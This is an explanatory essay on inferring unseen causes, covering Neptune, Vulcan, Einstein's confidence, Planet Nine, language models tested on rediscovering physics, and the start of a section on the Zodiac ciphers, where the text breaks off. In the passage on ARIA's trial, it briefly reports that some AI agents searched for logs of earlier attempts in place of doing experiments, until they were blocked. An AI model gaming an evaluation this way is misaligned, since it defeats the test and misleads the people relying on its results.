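The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice inferred an unseen planet from small errors in the predicted motion of a visible one. His first inference led to the discovery of Neptune, but the second planet, Vulcan, which he placed inside the orbit of Mercury, does not exist.

### The errors of Uranus

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, but astronomers had already recorded it at least 17 times since 1690, mistaking it for a star. Uranus takes 84 years to orbit the Sun and nobody had yet watched it complete an orbit, so the old sightings should have helped astronomers work out its path. But they could not find an orbit that fitted both the old sightings and the new ones (Krajnović 2016, *The contrivance of Neptune*).

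The errors were small. Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo (2024), in *The Discovery of Neptune Revisited*, put the error in 1832 at about 30 arcseconds, and their computer simulation of the planets gives a similar figure. By the 1840s it was between 50 and 100 arcseconds. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, and the full Moon is about 1,800 arcseconds across.)

Astronomers proposed several explanations. Some suspected the old observations were bad, but soon the new ones disagreed with the tables too. A comet might have struck Uranus around 1781, but a single blow would not explain why the errors kept changing. A resisting medium or a massive moon did not fit the data either. The remaining possibilities were that gravity worked differently so far from the Sun or that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Le Verrier would consider changing the law of gravity only as a last resort. He wrote in 1846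 that people had blamed the law for unexplained motions before, and closer study had always proved them wrong.

Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, reports that Le Verrier recalculated the effects of Jupiter and Saturn on Uranus, redid the corrections to the old sightings and selected 262 modern observations. His surviving manuscripts for the calculation run to about 1,300 pages, apparently all in his own handwriting.

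He then had to infer the planet from the errors. This was difficult because nobody had ever seen Uranus move without the disturbance, so its undisturbed orbit was also unknown. Even a simplified modern version of the problem has seven unknowns: the new planet's mass, its period, the date when Uranus overtook it, and four numbers describing the orbit of Uranus.

To get a solution, Le Verrier assumed that a single planet was responsible and that it moved in the plane of the Earth's orbit, since all the known planets move close to that plane. He also needed a starting value for its distance, which he took from the Titius-Bode rule. This rule of thumb puts the planets at 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), where n is 0 for Venus and rises by one for each planet after it, counting the asteroids as one planet. It gives 19.6 AU for Uranus, whose actual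 distance is 19.2 AU, and 38.8 AU for the next planet. The rule had no theoretical basis, but it had worked for Uranus and for the asteroids.

In June 1846 Le Verrier predicted the planet's direction to within about 10 degrees. By the end of August he had calculated a full orbit for it, which reduced the errors in Uranus's predicted positions to a few arcseconds for both old and new observations. Few astronomers were willing to search, so he wrote to Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory. Galle received the letter on 23 September and looked that night with a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, who suggested checking the stars against a new chart. They soon found an object that was not on the chart, and by the following night it had moved.

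Neptune was 52 arcminutes from Le Verrier's predicted position by Laskar's figures and 59 by Krajnović's, both just under one degree. A random guess along the plane of the planets would come within one degree about once in 180 tries. The sighting therefore provided about seven and a half bits of evidence for Le Verrier's calculation over the hypothesis that an undiscovered planet existed but could be anywhere in that plane.

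John Couch Adams in Cambridge had independently made a similar calculation, using the same rule for the distance. Krajnović considers it a remarkable achievement but notes that Adams's predictions varied by about 20 degrees and that he published none of them before the discovery. The predictions also misdirected James Challis, who was searching from Cambridge. Challis recorded Neptune on 4 and 12 August, but when he compared the two nights' lists to check his method, he stopped at star number 39, and Neptune was number 49. Galileo had also recorded Neptune, in 1612 and 1613.

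### Why the direction was right and the orbit wrong

After tracking Neptune for a while and finding a sighting from 1795, astronomers could calculate its true orbit, which differed greatly from both predictions. The figures below come from Krajnović, with the masses converted.

| | Le Verrier's prediction | Adams's prediction | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun (AU) | 36.2 | 37.3 | 30.1 |
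| Distance in 1846 (AU) | 33 | 32 | 30 |
| Eccentricity (0 for a circle) | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Period (years) | 217 | 227 | 165 |
| Mass (Earths) | 36 | 50 | 17 |

Le Verrier had also said that the average distance must lie between 35.04 and 37.90 AU. The true value is far outside that range.

Benjamin Peirce, a mathematician at Harvard, called the discovery of Neptune a "happy accident". In 1848 the French physicist Jacques Babinet said that nobody still believed Neptune was the planet Le Verrier had calculated. He proposed another planet beyond Neptune to account for the difference between the two.

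In his reply to Babinet, Le Verrier wrote that if he had put the planet in the wrong direction, nothing could have corrected the resulting error in its pull on Uranus. But if he put it too far away, he could make up for that by making it heavier, and he had done so. Krajnović takes the disturbance to be roughly proportional to the planet's mass divided by the square of its distance, while Laskar uses the cube. In both cases, a heavy planet far away and a lighter one nearer have almost the same effect, so observations of Uranus could hardly distinguish them.

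The direction came mainly from the timing. Uranus moves faster than Neptune and overtook it in 1822, so Neptune pulled Uranus forwards before then and backwards afterwards. The date of this reversal shows where Neptune was in 1822, whatever its mass. Le Verrier also had to work out how far Neptune had moved by 1846, and his two errors partly cancelled. His predicted planet had a period of 217 years, so it moved only 1.7 degrees a year on average, compared with 2.2 for Neptune. But its predicted orbit was elongated and brought it closest to the Sun, where it moves fastest, in about 1826. Over the next two decades it therefore moved about 2 degrees a year, close to Neptune's speed.

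Uncertainty about Uranus's undisturbed orbit added to the ambiguity. Neptune's pull alone would shift Uranus by almost 550 arcseconds, but a slightly different orbit for Uranus produces a shift of about 500, and in the early 1800s the two nearly cancelled. Astronomers who fitted an orbit to the observations therefore unknowingly absorbed most of Neptune's effect into it, and only the remainder was visible as errors.

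Peirce later accepted that Neptune could explain the motion of Uranus. His phrase seems unfair as a description of the predicted direction, which the data supported well, but it fits the orbit better. Le Verrier claimed only that his theory gave Neptune's position over 80 years to within seven and a half degrees. He said that Neptune had noticeably disturbed Uranus only between 1812 and 1842, and that asking for its position long after that was asking for a miracle.

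### Vulcan

Le Verrier returned to Mercury in 1859. Mercury sometimes passes in front of the Sun, and observers can time these transits very precisely. His theory did not fit the 21 transits he had, which dated from 1697 to 1848. The error was in the motion of Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun. The pull of the other planets makes this point move slowly round the Sun, by 526.7 arcseconds a century according to his calculations. When he added another 38 arcseconds a century, the theory fitted every transit to within a second.

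Le Verrier first looked for a cause among the known planets. Making Venus a tenth heavier would have produced Mercury's extra motion, but it would also have changed the tilt of the Earth's axis faster than observations allowed. He concluded that something unknown was acting on Mercury, either a planet closer to the Sun or a swarm of smaller bodies. He was puzzled that nobody had seen such a planet cross the Sun's disc, which was one reason he considered a swarm.

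In December a country doctor and amateur astronomer, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to Le Verrier that he had seen a small body cross the Sun on 26 March. Le Verrier arrived at his house unannounced on 31 December, inspected the instruments, questioned him in detail and left convinced. He reported the sighting to the Academy of Sciences two days later. Nobody saw the planet again, though Le Verrier looked for it for years.

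The reasoning was much the same as in 1846, but the data contained less information. The errors in Uranus's motion had risen, fallen and reversed as Uranus passed Neptune, and the timing of those changes showed where to look. The error in Mercury's motion was a single steady drift. Averaged over many orbits, an inner planet pulls on Mercury much like a ring of the same mass, so the drift depends on the planet's mass and distance but not on its position along its orbit. Even if Vulcan had existed, astronomers could not have used the 38 arcseconds to work out where to point a telescope.

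The true cause was the one that Le Verrier had kept as a last resort. In general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915, an orbit does not quite close, even if nothing but the Sun acts on the planet. On each orbit the perihelion moves forward by an angle, in radians, of

6πGM/(ac²(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a the planet's average distance and e its eccentricity. For the Sun, GM/c² is 1,477 metres. Mercury has an average distance of 57.9 million kilometres and an eccentricity of 0.2056, so a(1 − e²) is 55.5 million kilometres. The formula gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes 415.2 orbits in a century, which makes 43.0 arcseconds.

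Le Verrier's 38 arcseconds was therefore about 12 per cent too low, but the effect he had found was real. Einstein could not adjust anything in the formula to fit Mercury, whereas a hidden planet of suitable mass could have explained 20 arcseconds or 200 equally well. The agreement is therefore much stronger evidence for general relativity than it would have been for Vulcan.

Le Verrier's choice was understandable, because in 1859 unseen planets had a good record as explanations, largely thanks to him, and revisions of the law of gravity had a bad one. The right theory was not among the hypotheses he could consider, except as the vague possibility that gravity might not work as Newton had said.

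### How much evidence a correct theory implies

In 1919 Arthur Eddington led expeditions to observe a solar eclipse and test whether gravity bends light as Einstein predicted. According to a well-known story, someone asked Einstein what he would do if the results contradicted his theory, and he replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defends this reply in *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007). His claim about the falling apple also concerns how easily a mind could arrive at general relativity.

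He calculates that singling out one of 100 million equally probable hypotheses as more likely than not takes about 27 bits of evidence (2²⁷ is about 134 million). A test that only one wrong hypothesis in a million would pass (about 20 bits) still leaves about a hundred candidates. Hunches need the same amount of evidence, because they are processes in a brain and cannot pick out the right answer using evidence the brain does not have.

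Yudkowsky argues that when Einstein first wrote down the right equations, he must already have had enough evidence to single them out from all the alternatives. It would be a strange coincidence if he had just enough, say 29.5 bits for a theory that took 29.3 bits to find. Human brains also use evidence inefficiently, so he probably had far more than an ideal reasoner would need to be nearly certain.

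The economist Robin Hanson objected that most theorists think they have the right theory and are wrong, so Einstein could have been "a lucky draw from the same process". Another reader pointed out that coin flips can also select a theory, though nobody would call them evidence. A third suspected that Einstein had simply put his faith in a particular branch of mathematics, while dozens or hundreds of other physicists put theirs in branches that led nowhere.

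Yudkowsky answered that luck cannot explain much of the theorists' success. People do propose wrong theories, but not quintillions for every right one. Even if they propose ten for each right one, the successful theorists must have had a great deal of evidence.

That is true, but it supports only half of the argument. Suppose that observations have reduced 100 million hypotheses to 100, and that 100 theorists each adopt a different one. One of them will be right. She had 20 bits of evidence, far more than a blind guesser, but she got the last seven bits by luck and should have given her theory a probability of 1 per cent. It isn't much of a coincidence for a theorist to have slightly too little evidence, since people often start guessing before the evidence is complete. By the same reasoning, ten wrong theories for each right one would justify a confidence of about 9 per cent, if all the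 theorists had equally good evidence.

Vulcan raises another problem for Yudkowsky's argument. He infers that Einstein had enough evidence from the fact that Einstein was right, but Einstein could not use that fact in advance. Le Verrier had also singled out one explanation after years of careful work, and it fit the data very well. He had been right about Neptune, a very similar case, just as Einstein had been right about special relativity. Le Verrier could not have used Yudkowsky's argument to discover in 1859 that he was wrong about Vulcan. The count of bits also assumes that the true theory is among the 100 million, and it was not among the theories Le Verrier considered.

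Einstein may still have been entitled to a good deal of confidence, but for more specific reasons. He had the result for Mercury four years before the eclipse. If a wrong theory were equally likely to give any drift between −100 and 100 arcseconds a century, it would come within one arcsecond of the observed value about once in a hundred tries, so the match provided six or seven bits of evidence. The rest had to come mostly from the requirements he placed on the theory. It had to take the same form in all coordinate systems, conserve energy and momentum, and agree with Newton's theory where gravity is weak. If gravity is also purely a matter of curvature, in the simplest mathematical form, these requirements leave only one set of equations, with one adjustable constant. Choosing the requirements was the difficult step, and whether a machine could repeat it is a separate question. Einstein's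 confidence should have depended on how well the evidence supported each requirement, which the count of bits does not measure.

### Planet Nine

The discovery of Neptune encouraged astronomers to look for a ninth planet in the same way. Early in the twentieth century, Percival Lowell thought that small errors in the orbits of Uranus and Neptune pointed to one, and in 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto at Lowell's observatory. This was a coincidence, because Pluto is too small to have caused those errors. Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo calculate that it shifts Neptune's position by only a few thousandths of an arcsecond over a whole orbit of Neptune. A planet at 77 AU would need about 13 times the mass of the Earth, thousands of times Pluto's, to disturb Neptune as much as Neptune disturbed Uranus.

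The present hypothesis dates from 2016 and rests on a different kind of data, the orbits of six small icy bodies far beyond Neptune. According to La Opinión's *Por qué los científicos creen que están cerca de resolver el misterio* (2026), Konstantin Batygin and Michael Brown of the California Institute of Technology argued that only a planet about ten times as massive as the Earth could explain why these orbits are tilted and elongated. The planet would be on average about 20 times as far from the Sun as Neptune and might take 20,000 years to orbit it. The main evidence is that the long axes of the small bodies' orbits seem to point in roughly the same direction, when they should have drifted apart over time unless something held them in place.

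Sceptics reply that the clustering may come from where astronomers have looked. These bodies shine by reflected sunlight, so one twice as far away appears about 16 times fainter, and telescopes usually find them only near perihelion. A survey that covers one part of the sky will therefore find mostly bodies with their perihelia in that part, even if the orbits point equally in all directions. This bias is hard to correct for because the known bodies come from many surveys, each with its own coverage, seasons and weather.

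Siraj, Chyba and Tremaine (2026), in *Measuring Apsidal Clustering*, found a way to avoid most of the problem. Take a body at a known position, on an orbit of known size, shape and plane. It is either approaching the Sun or moving away, so the long axis can point in only two directions. A telescope would detect the body equally easily in either case, which means that the survey's coverage cannot affect which of the two is true. If the orbits really cluster, the bodies should favour whichever direction lies nearer to the cluster. (The method assumes that the clustering does not depend on the size or shape of the orbit.)

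With the 21 suitable bodies known by early 2025, this method gives a significance of 2.7 standard deviations. Adding four more lowers it to 1.9, and two of those four cause almost the whole drop. The likelihood ratio for clustering over no clustering falls from about 38 to 1 (5.3 bits) to about 6 to 1 (2.6 bits). Even the lower ratio overstates the evidence, because Siraj and colleagues chose the strength and direction of the clustering to fit the data as well as possible. The direction is uncertain by about half the sky, and they conclude that earlier searches relied on overly narrow maps of the planet's likely position.

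Brown has other grounds for his belief. In KIOS's *If Planet Nine is out there, this telescope might actually find it* (2025), he said he was "extraordinarily confident" and that an obscure gravitational effect had finally convinced him. Diario de Avisos' *Más allá de Neptuno hay algo* describes a study by Batygin, Brown and two colleagues of 17 bodies that cross Neptune's orbit at low inclinations. Their simulations, which covered billions of years, matched the observed orbits much better when they included the planet. This evidence is independent of the clustering, but its strength depends on how well the simulations represent everything else that has acted on these bodies.

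Some physicists have suggested that the object could be a small black hole left over from the early universe instead of a planet. At that distance, it would affect the orbits in the same way as a planet of equal mass, so astronomers could never distinguish between them using the orbits alone.

Nobody has confirmed a sighting of Planet Nine. The most publicized candidate comes from two infrared surveys, made in 1983 and 2006. According to the Bulgarian news article *Пробив в търсенето на Деветата планета*, a team led from Taiwan looked for a planet of 7 to 17 Earth masses at 500 to 700 AU. They searched for pairs of faint sources that might be one slowly moving body, and narrowed 22 possible pairs to one, whose positions are 47 arcminutes apart. The team presents it only as a target for further observation. Two positions recorded 23 years apart cannot show that the sources are the same object,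 and among millions of sources some pairs will match by chance.

The best prospect is the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which photographs the whole southern sky every few nights. Its ten-year survey began in June 2026, according to DCNews' *O nouă posibilă planetă, descoperită de oamenii de știință*. Vanguardia's *Un nuevo planeta enano es detectado más allá de Plutón. Posiblemente* reports that the observatory has already found about 2,300 bodies beyond Pluto, increasing the known population by half. Few of them have orbits distant enough to help in the search for Planet Nine. Two exceptions in an early batch travel out to about 1,000 AU, according to Spider's Web's *Kosmiczny potwór otworzył oko. Rozpoczęło się polowanie na Dziewiątą Planetę* (2026).

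In October 2026 the team announced its largest find so far, a possible dwarf planet called 2026 ED138. It is not evidence for or against Planet Nine. Like Neptune, it had been recorded before anyone noticed it. Universe Today's *The Rubin Observatory Finds Its First Dwarf Planet Candidate* reports that it appears in another telescope's images from as early as 2016. Matthew Holman, who discovered it, said that capable amateurs could have found it with their own equipment.

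Scott Sheppard, one of the first astronomers to suggest a distant planet, told KIOS in 2025 that too few bodies were known yet to settle whether it exists. He gave Rubin a 70 to 80 per cent chance of finding the planet if it does. A clear sighting would settle the question, but on his estimate, failing to find the planet would provide only about two bits of evidence against it. The survey could still miss a small, dark planet near the far end of the predicted range.

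## Language models asked to rediscover physics

Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence could find general relativity from a few frames of video is hard to test on existing AI systems, because their training data already includes the theory. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test that avoids this problem. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, meaning artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities.

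This task is easier than Yudkowsky's because the system would start with everything physicists had written by 1911 rather than three pictures of an apple. But it tests the same idea, that people may already have the evidence for a theory before anyone thinks of it.

### Conditions for a fair test

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) had already described a more general version. A committee chooses a past breakthrough in physics or mathematics, where experts can check whether the machine's answer is formally equivalent to the historical one. The committee avoids lucky discoveries, such as penicillin. The developers submit their training method before they learn which breakthrough was chosen, and they may not tune the system for it afterwards. The committee then supplies data from before the breakthrough and the questions that puzzled scientists at the time.

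The machine can also request experiments. A separate team provides the results if scientists of the period could have done the experiment, but may refuse one that would have cost far more than the original discovery. The machine stops when it has an answer or decides that it cannot find one. The committee must not even suggest that an answer exists, so that the machine remains free to give up.

Benrimoh and colleagues think passing the test would strongly indicate the potential for superintelligence, but failing it would prove less. Modern AI systems rely on huge amounts of data, and far less existed in 1905, so a system that failed with the text of that time might still make comparable discoveries with today's.

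### Models trained on old text

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Several groups have recently trained "vintage" models on historical text alone. One is Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis, which *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes as an attempt at Hassabis's test. Hla used text from before 1900, which makes the task harder because the model would first have to discover special relativity (1905). In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) chose a cutoff much closer to the one Hassabis suggested. Their model has 7.24 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 54 billion tokens.

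*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. It was the largest vintage model that its makers knew of in April 2026. Talkie cannot be used for Hassabis's test, because its training text covers a period when people had already been writing about general relativity for 15 years. Its makers hope that models like it will show whether a machine can anticipate later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines, but their measurements so far are less ambitious.

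In one experiment, researchers gave the language model talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how improbable each was under the model, in bits per byte of text. An extra tenth of a bit per byte makes a 100-character description about a thousand times less probable. Events after the model's training cutoff scored higher, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and the scores levelled off for later events.

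In another experiment, vintage models tried to write programs in Python, a language invented about 60 years after the cutoff. The prompts contained a few example programs, and a model counted as solving a problem if at least one of 100 attempts worked. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on web text, though they improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. In the best case, Talkie took a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it understands inverse functions, but a single changed character is weak evidence of that.

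### Small size or missing information

If a model trained only on old text fails to find general relativity, the text may not contain enough evidence, or the model may be too weak to use it. To separate these explanations, Levine and colleagues compared talkie, one such model, with a "modern twin" that had the same design and was trained on web text with the same amount of computing. Talkie did about as well as its twin on language understanding and numeracy but worse on average, particularly on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, so about half of it came from missing information.

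They suspect that poor transcription explains part of the rest. All of talkie's training text came from paper, and conventional scanning software makes many mistakes. In a controlled comparison, models trained on its transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

*Chronologic* (2026), an independent benchmark of how well language models represent the past, suggests that model size also matters a great deal. Talkie does best when the test measures the probability each model assigns to authentic answers from the period. But on period knowledge, talkie scores only 20 to 23, compared with 94 for Kimi K3 and 98 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, two current models. Missing information can't be the main reason, because talkie learned from text of the period. Qwen2.5, a family of modern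 models, scores 25.5 with 7 billion parameters and 50.2 with 72 billion.

A modern twin cannot settle the question for general relativity, because it could recall the theory from its training data. Researchers also cannot easily make vintage models much stronger, because the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. If that model failed, we would learn little about what a superintelligence could infer from the same text.

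### Leaks and hints

A success could also be misleading, because later knowledge can leak into the training text. Libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a book, and editors add new introductions and footnotes to old ones. Levine and colleagues built a filter for such material, but talkie's answers still identified Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and named some of his laws. They also included some facts about World War II and the division of Germany. Even if the leaked material that got past the filter made up only one millionth of the training text, it would amount to 260,000 tokens, enough for a couple of books on relativity.

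Modern software is another source of leaks. The most accurate transcription systems use AI models that sometimes insert modern facts into old documents, so talkie's makers avoided them. But they used Claude, a modern model, to judge talkie's answers while training it to hold conversations, and this training left an earlier version speaking in the numbered lists popular on websites. Luo and colleagues restrict their model's training answers to vocabulary from the historical sources and check for leaks using 2,344 events. This check should catch leaked events, but a leaked idea about space and time would be harder to spot.

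Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 would be simpler, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that this does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question.

The experimenter can also give away part of the answer by choosing which observations to show the model. Suppose physicists in 1905 knew of a thousand puzzling results, and someone who has read Einstein picks out the three that matter most. There are about 166 million ways to choose three results from a thousand, so the choice alone can supply up to 27 bits of information.

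Physicists at the time could not easily tell which results mattered. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, and found no effect. Many physicists kept the ether and assumed that something was hiding its effects, as Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, although in hindsight the result looks like decisive evidence for special relativity. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink in their direction of motion, by just enough to cancel the expected signal.

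Benrimoh and colleagues want historians of science to write the questions without hints, but their own example shows how hard this is. They suggest asking the machine to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, without the insight of relativity. But nobody had observed time dilation in 1905. It was a consequence of relativity, so the machine would learn from the question what to look for.

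Hassabis's choice of year has a similar problem. General relativity grew out of the equivalence principle, the idea that nobody in a small closed room can distinguish gravity from acceleration. Einstein published it in 1907 and used it in 1911 to argue that gravity bends light. A complete library from 1911 would contain both papers, and the machine would only have to recognize their importance and finish the work. (Both were in German, so a model trained on English text might miss them.) A cutoff early in 1907 would test much better whether a machine could come up with the idea itself.

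### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Researchers can avoid leaks by training a model only on simulated data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on simulated planetary orbits. They wanted to know whether a model that had learned to predict orbits, as Johannes Kepler did, would also learn the law of gravity behind them, as Isaac Newton did.

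Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and recorded the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the next position. The model was tiny by current standards, with 109 million parameters, but its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

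The researchers then trained the same network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should have been enough. They gave it 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then repeated this on 10,000 simulated systems. To find the law implied by the network's predictions, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five different samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three did not include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

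The comparison is not quite fair, because very little can be learned about a planet's mass from the recorded positions. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet, but the planet is also harder to accelerate, so its path is almost the same. The mass could be inferred only from the small movement of the sun. The researchers divided space into cells about 2 million kilometres wide, and a planet like Jupiter shifts its sun by only about a third of that. Even Newton could hardly have worked out the force on most of these planets from their positions, since the force depends on their mass, but he would have found that it falls with the square of the distance. The network's predictions were also poor in our own solar system, where the sample of true forces provided some information about the masses.

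The network therefore seems to have learned shortcuts that work for predicting positions and little else. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Models that had learned to predict legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board allowed the same next moves as the real one, which was all their task required.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the failure to missing inductive biases. One is a preference for using only the recent past. With a long record of a planet's positions, a network can fit an ellipse and use it to predict the planet's path, as Kepler did. If it sees only the last few positions, it has to work out how the planet is accelerating, which leads to a law of force. With this restriction and two other biases, which help the network represent space smoothly and stably, transformers learned the Newtonian model,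 so the earlier failure does not show that they are incapable of learning Newton's law. These biases are quite general, but the people who chose them knew which law they wanted the network to find.

### Invented laws

Researchers can test the most capable models with invented laws of nature, which the models cannot have learned by reading. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (June 2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a trial of this kind. ARIA built five virtual worlds, for physics, chemistry, genetics, ecology, and cause and effect, each with about five hidden rules that do not hold on Earth. A system called Albert had up to 24 hours in each world to discover the rules, using three to six simulated instruments.

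Albert consists of several copies of a language model with different jobs. One makes the first observations, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third chooses which to test, and a fourth carries out the experiment. The cycle repeats until the system concludes that it has found all the rules or runs out of time.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal rule but only two of the chemistry rules. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in the physics, genetics or ecology world, and some of the rules in those three worlds were not found by any model. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months.

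ARIA scored models generously. It ran each model three times in each world and kept the best result, so a model with a one-in-three chance of finding everything in each run would have about a 70 per cent chance of a perfect score. It also did not penalize wrong rules, so a model could gain by submitting a long list of guesses. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, until ARIA blocked their access.

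Still, the trial is good evidence that language models can discover rules they have not read about when they can choose their own experiments, but weaker evidence that they could discover general relativity. Albert knew that each world had rules to find, and people had written those rules in terms they already understood, whereas Einstein had to change what physicists meant by space and time. ARIA keeps the rules secret to keep them out of training data, which also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how strange the rules are.

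### Did Einstein have any evidence to fit?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks current language models would fail Hassabis's test however much they had read. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a general rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from given premises, and abduction proposes an explanation for a surprising fact. He argues that AI is good at induction and quickly mastering deduction, but that neither could have produced general relativity.

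Zahavy argues that induction would have failed to produce general relativity because Newton's theory fitted the data almost perfectly. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to a hypothetical planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction could not have supplied the theory's axioms either, because it has to start from them. In his view, Einstein found them by imagining physical experiences, such as falling from a roof and feeling no weight. Language models have never felt weight, and Zahavy concludes that they are "structurally incapable" of making this jump.

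Zahavy is right that the error was small. Mercury travels about 538 million arcseconds around the Sun in a century, and Newton's theory was off by 43. But even if astronomers had been uncertain about the drift by as much as 4 arcseconds, the 43-arcsecond error would have provided about 80 bits of evidence against Newton's theory with only the known planets. It couldn't show whether to add a planet or change the theory.

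Einstein also had evidence that did not look like an anomaly: the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. In Newton's theory, a body's inertial mass measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls on it, but nothing explains why the two should be equal. Zahavy notes that Newton had confirmed their equality to one part in a thousand and Loránd Eötvös to one part in a billion. Suppose one theory allows the ratio to differ from 1 by anything up to 100 per cent, with all values equally probable, and another requires it to be exactly 1. Eötvös's result then favours the second theory by a factor of a billion, or about 30 bits. A follower of Newton could avoid this penalty by adding the equality as an extra assumption, as physicists had in effect done. But the equivalence principle explained the coincidence already present in the data.

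Newton's theory of gravity also conflicted with special relativity, because Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance and special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. Two theories that contradict each other cannot both be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. A physicist who was 99 per cent confident in each would have to lower at least one of them to 50 per cent or less on noticing the contradiction, even without new observations. All the experiments that supported special relativity then count against Newton's theory. This is consistent with the rule that calculation cannot add information to data, because the evidence against Newton already existed before physicists worked out what it implied.

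Zahavy accepts much of this. He writes that a conflict of this kind drove Einstein, and that an AI system could plausibly detect one, much as it finds a bug in a program. But he rightly points out that finding the error does not fix it, and several fixes were possible. In 1913, for example, the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity but in which gravity does not bend light.

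Newton's theory had little error to correct, but the early attempts to replace it had plenty, so data helped to choose among them. Nordström's theory got Mercury's drift wrong, as did the equations that Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published in 1913. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein abandoned those equations partly because of this failure.

The evidence was therefore better than Zahavy suggests, although somebody still had to think of the equivalence principle. His claim that this takes physical experience is the weakest part of his argument. He supports it with Einstein's descriptions of his own thinking, which show how one person found the idea but not that it is the only way. He also says that ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a hidden rule from a few examples, already tests part of abduction. OpenAI's o3 model scored much higher than earlier models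 on these puzzles in December 2024, more than a year before his paper. Zahavy answers that the puzzles leave out imagined physical experience, but this assumes that the experience is necessary.

Shalyt and colleagues agree that Einstein started from principles rather than from Mercury's orbit, but they see no fundamental limit on machine creativity. They point to recent results in mathematics, including an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. They also say that no AI system has yet made a discovery by introducing a new principle or mathematical framework. They think new ideas are easy to come up with, and the hard part is judging which are worth years of work. Physicists rarely write down how they make that judgement, so models have little to learn it from.

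One proposed system would adopt temporary axioms, use algebra software to work out their consequences, and revise the axioms whenever it found a contradiction. Contradictions would guide the search as prediction errors guide ordinary training. This would supply the signal that Zahavy says was missing, but the system would still need a way to come up with good axioms.

Their version of the 1911 test would give the machine observations from before relativity and a set of "consistency constraints". The choice of constraints could decide the result. If the constraints include the requirements Einstein eventually placed on his theory, the machine only has to find equations that satisfy them, which Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly do. If the constraints include only what physicists agreed on before 1907, the machine also has to find the equivalence principle.

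Shalyt and colleagues also consider what it would mean if AI systems passed such historical tests, or found simple laws in invented worlds, but still produced no comparable theory about the real world. The remaining laws of physics might then be too complicated to find this way, or we might be unable to test them with any experiment we can do.

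## The Zodiac ciphers and the limits of codebreaking

In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon published a way to calculate how much evidence a coded message provides about its solution. Two messages from the Zodiac show how it works. The Zodiac was an unidentified man who killed at least five people in northern California in the late 1960s and sent coded messages to newspapers. In 2020 three private researchers solved a 340-symbol message that he had mailed in November 1969. The 13-symbol message he sent five months later has no confirmed solution.

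### Solving the long cipher

Donald Harden, a teacher, and his wife Bettye solved the Zodiac's first cipher, which had 408 symbols, by trial and error in about a week. Oranchak, Blake and Van Eycke (2024) explain in *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher* that the first cipher gave common letters several symbols each. E, the most common letter in English, had seven, which hid its frequency.

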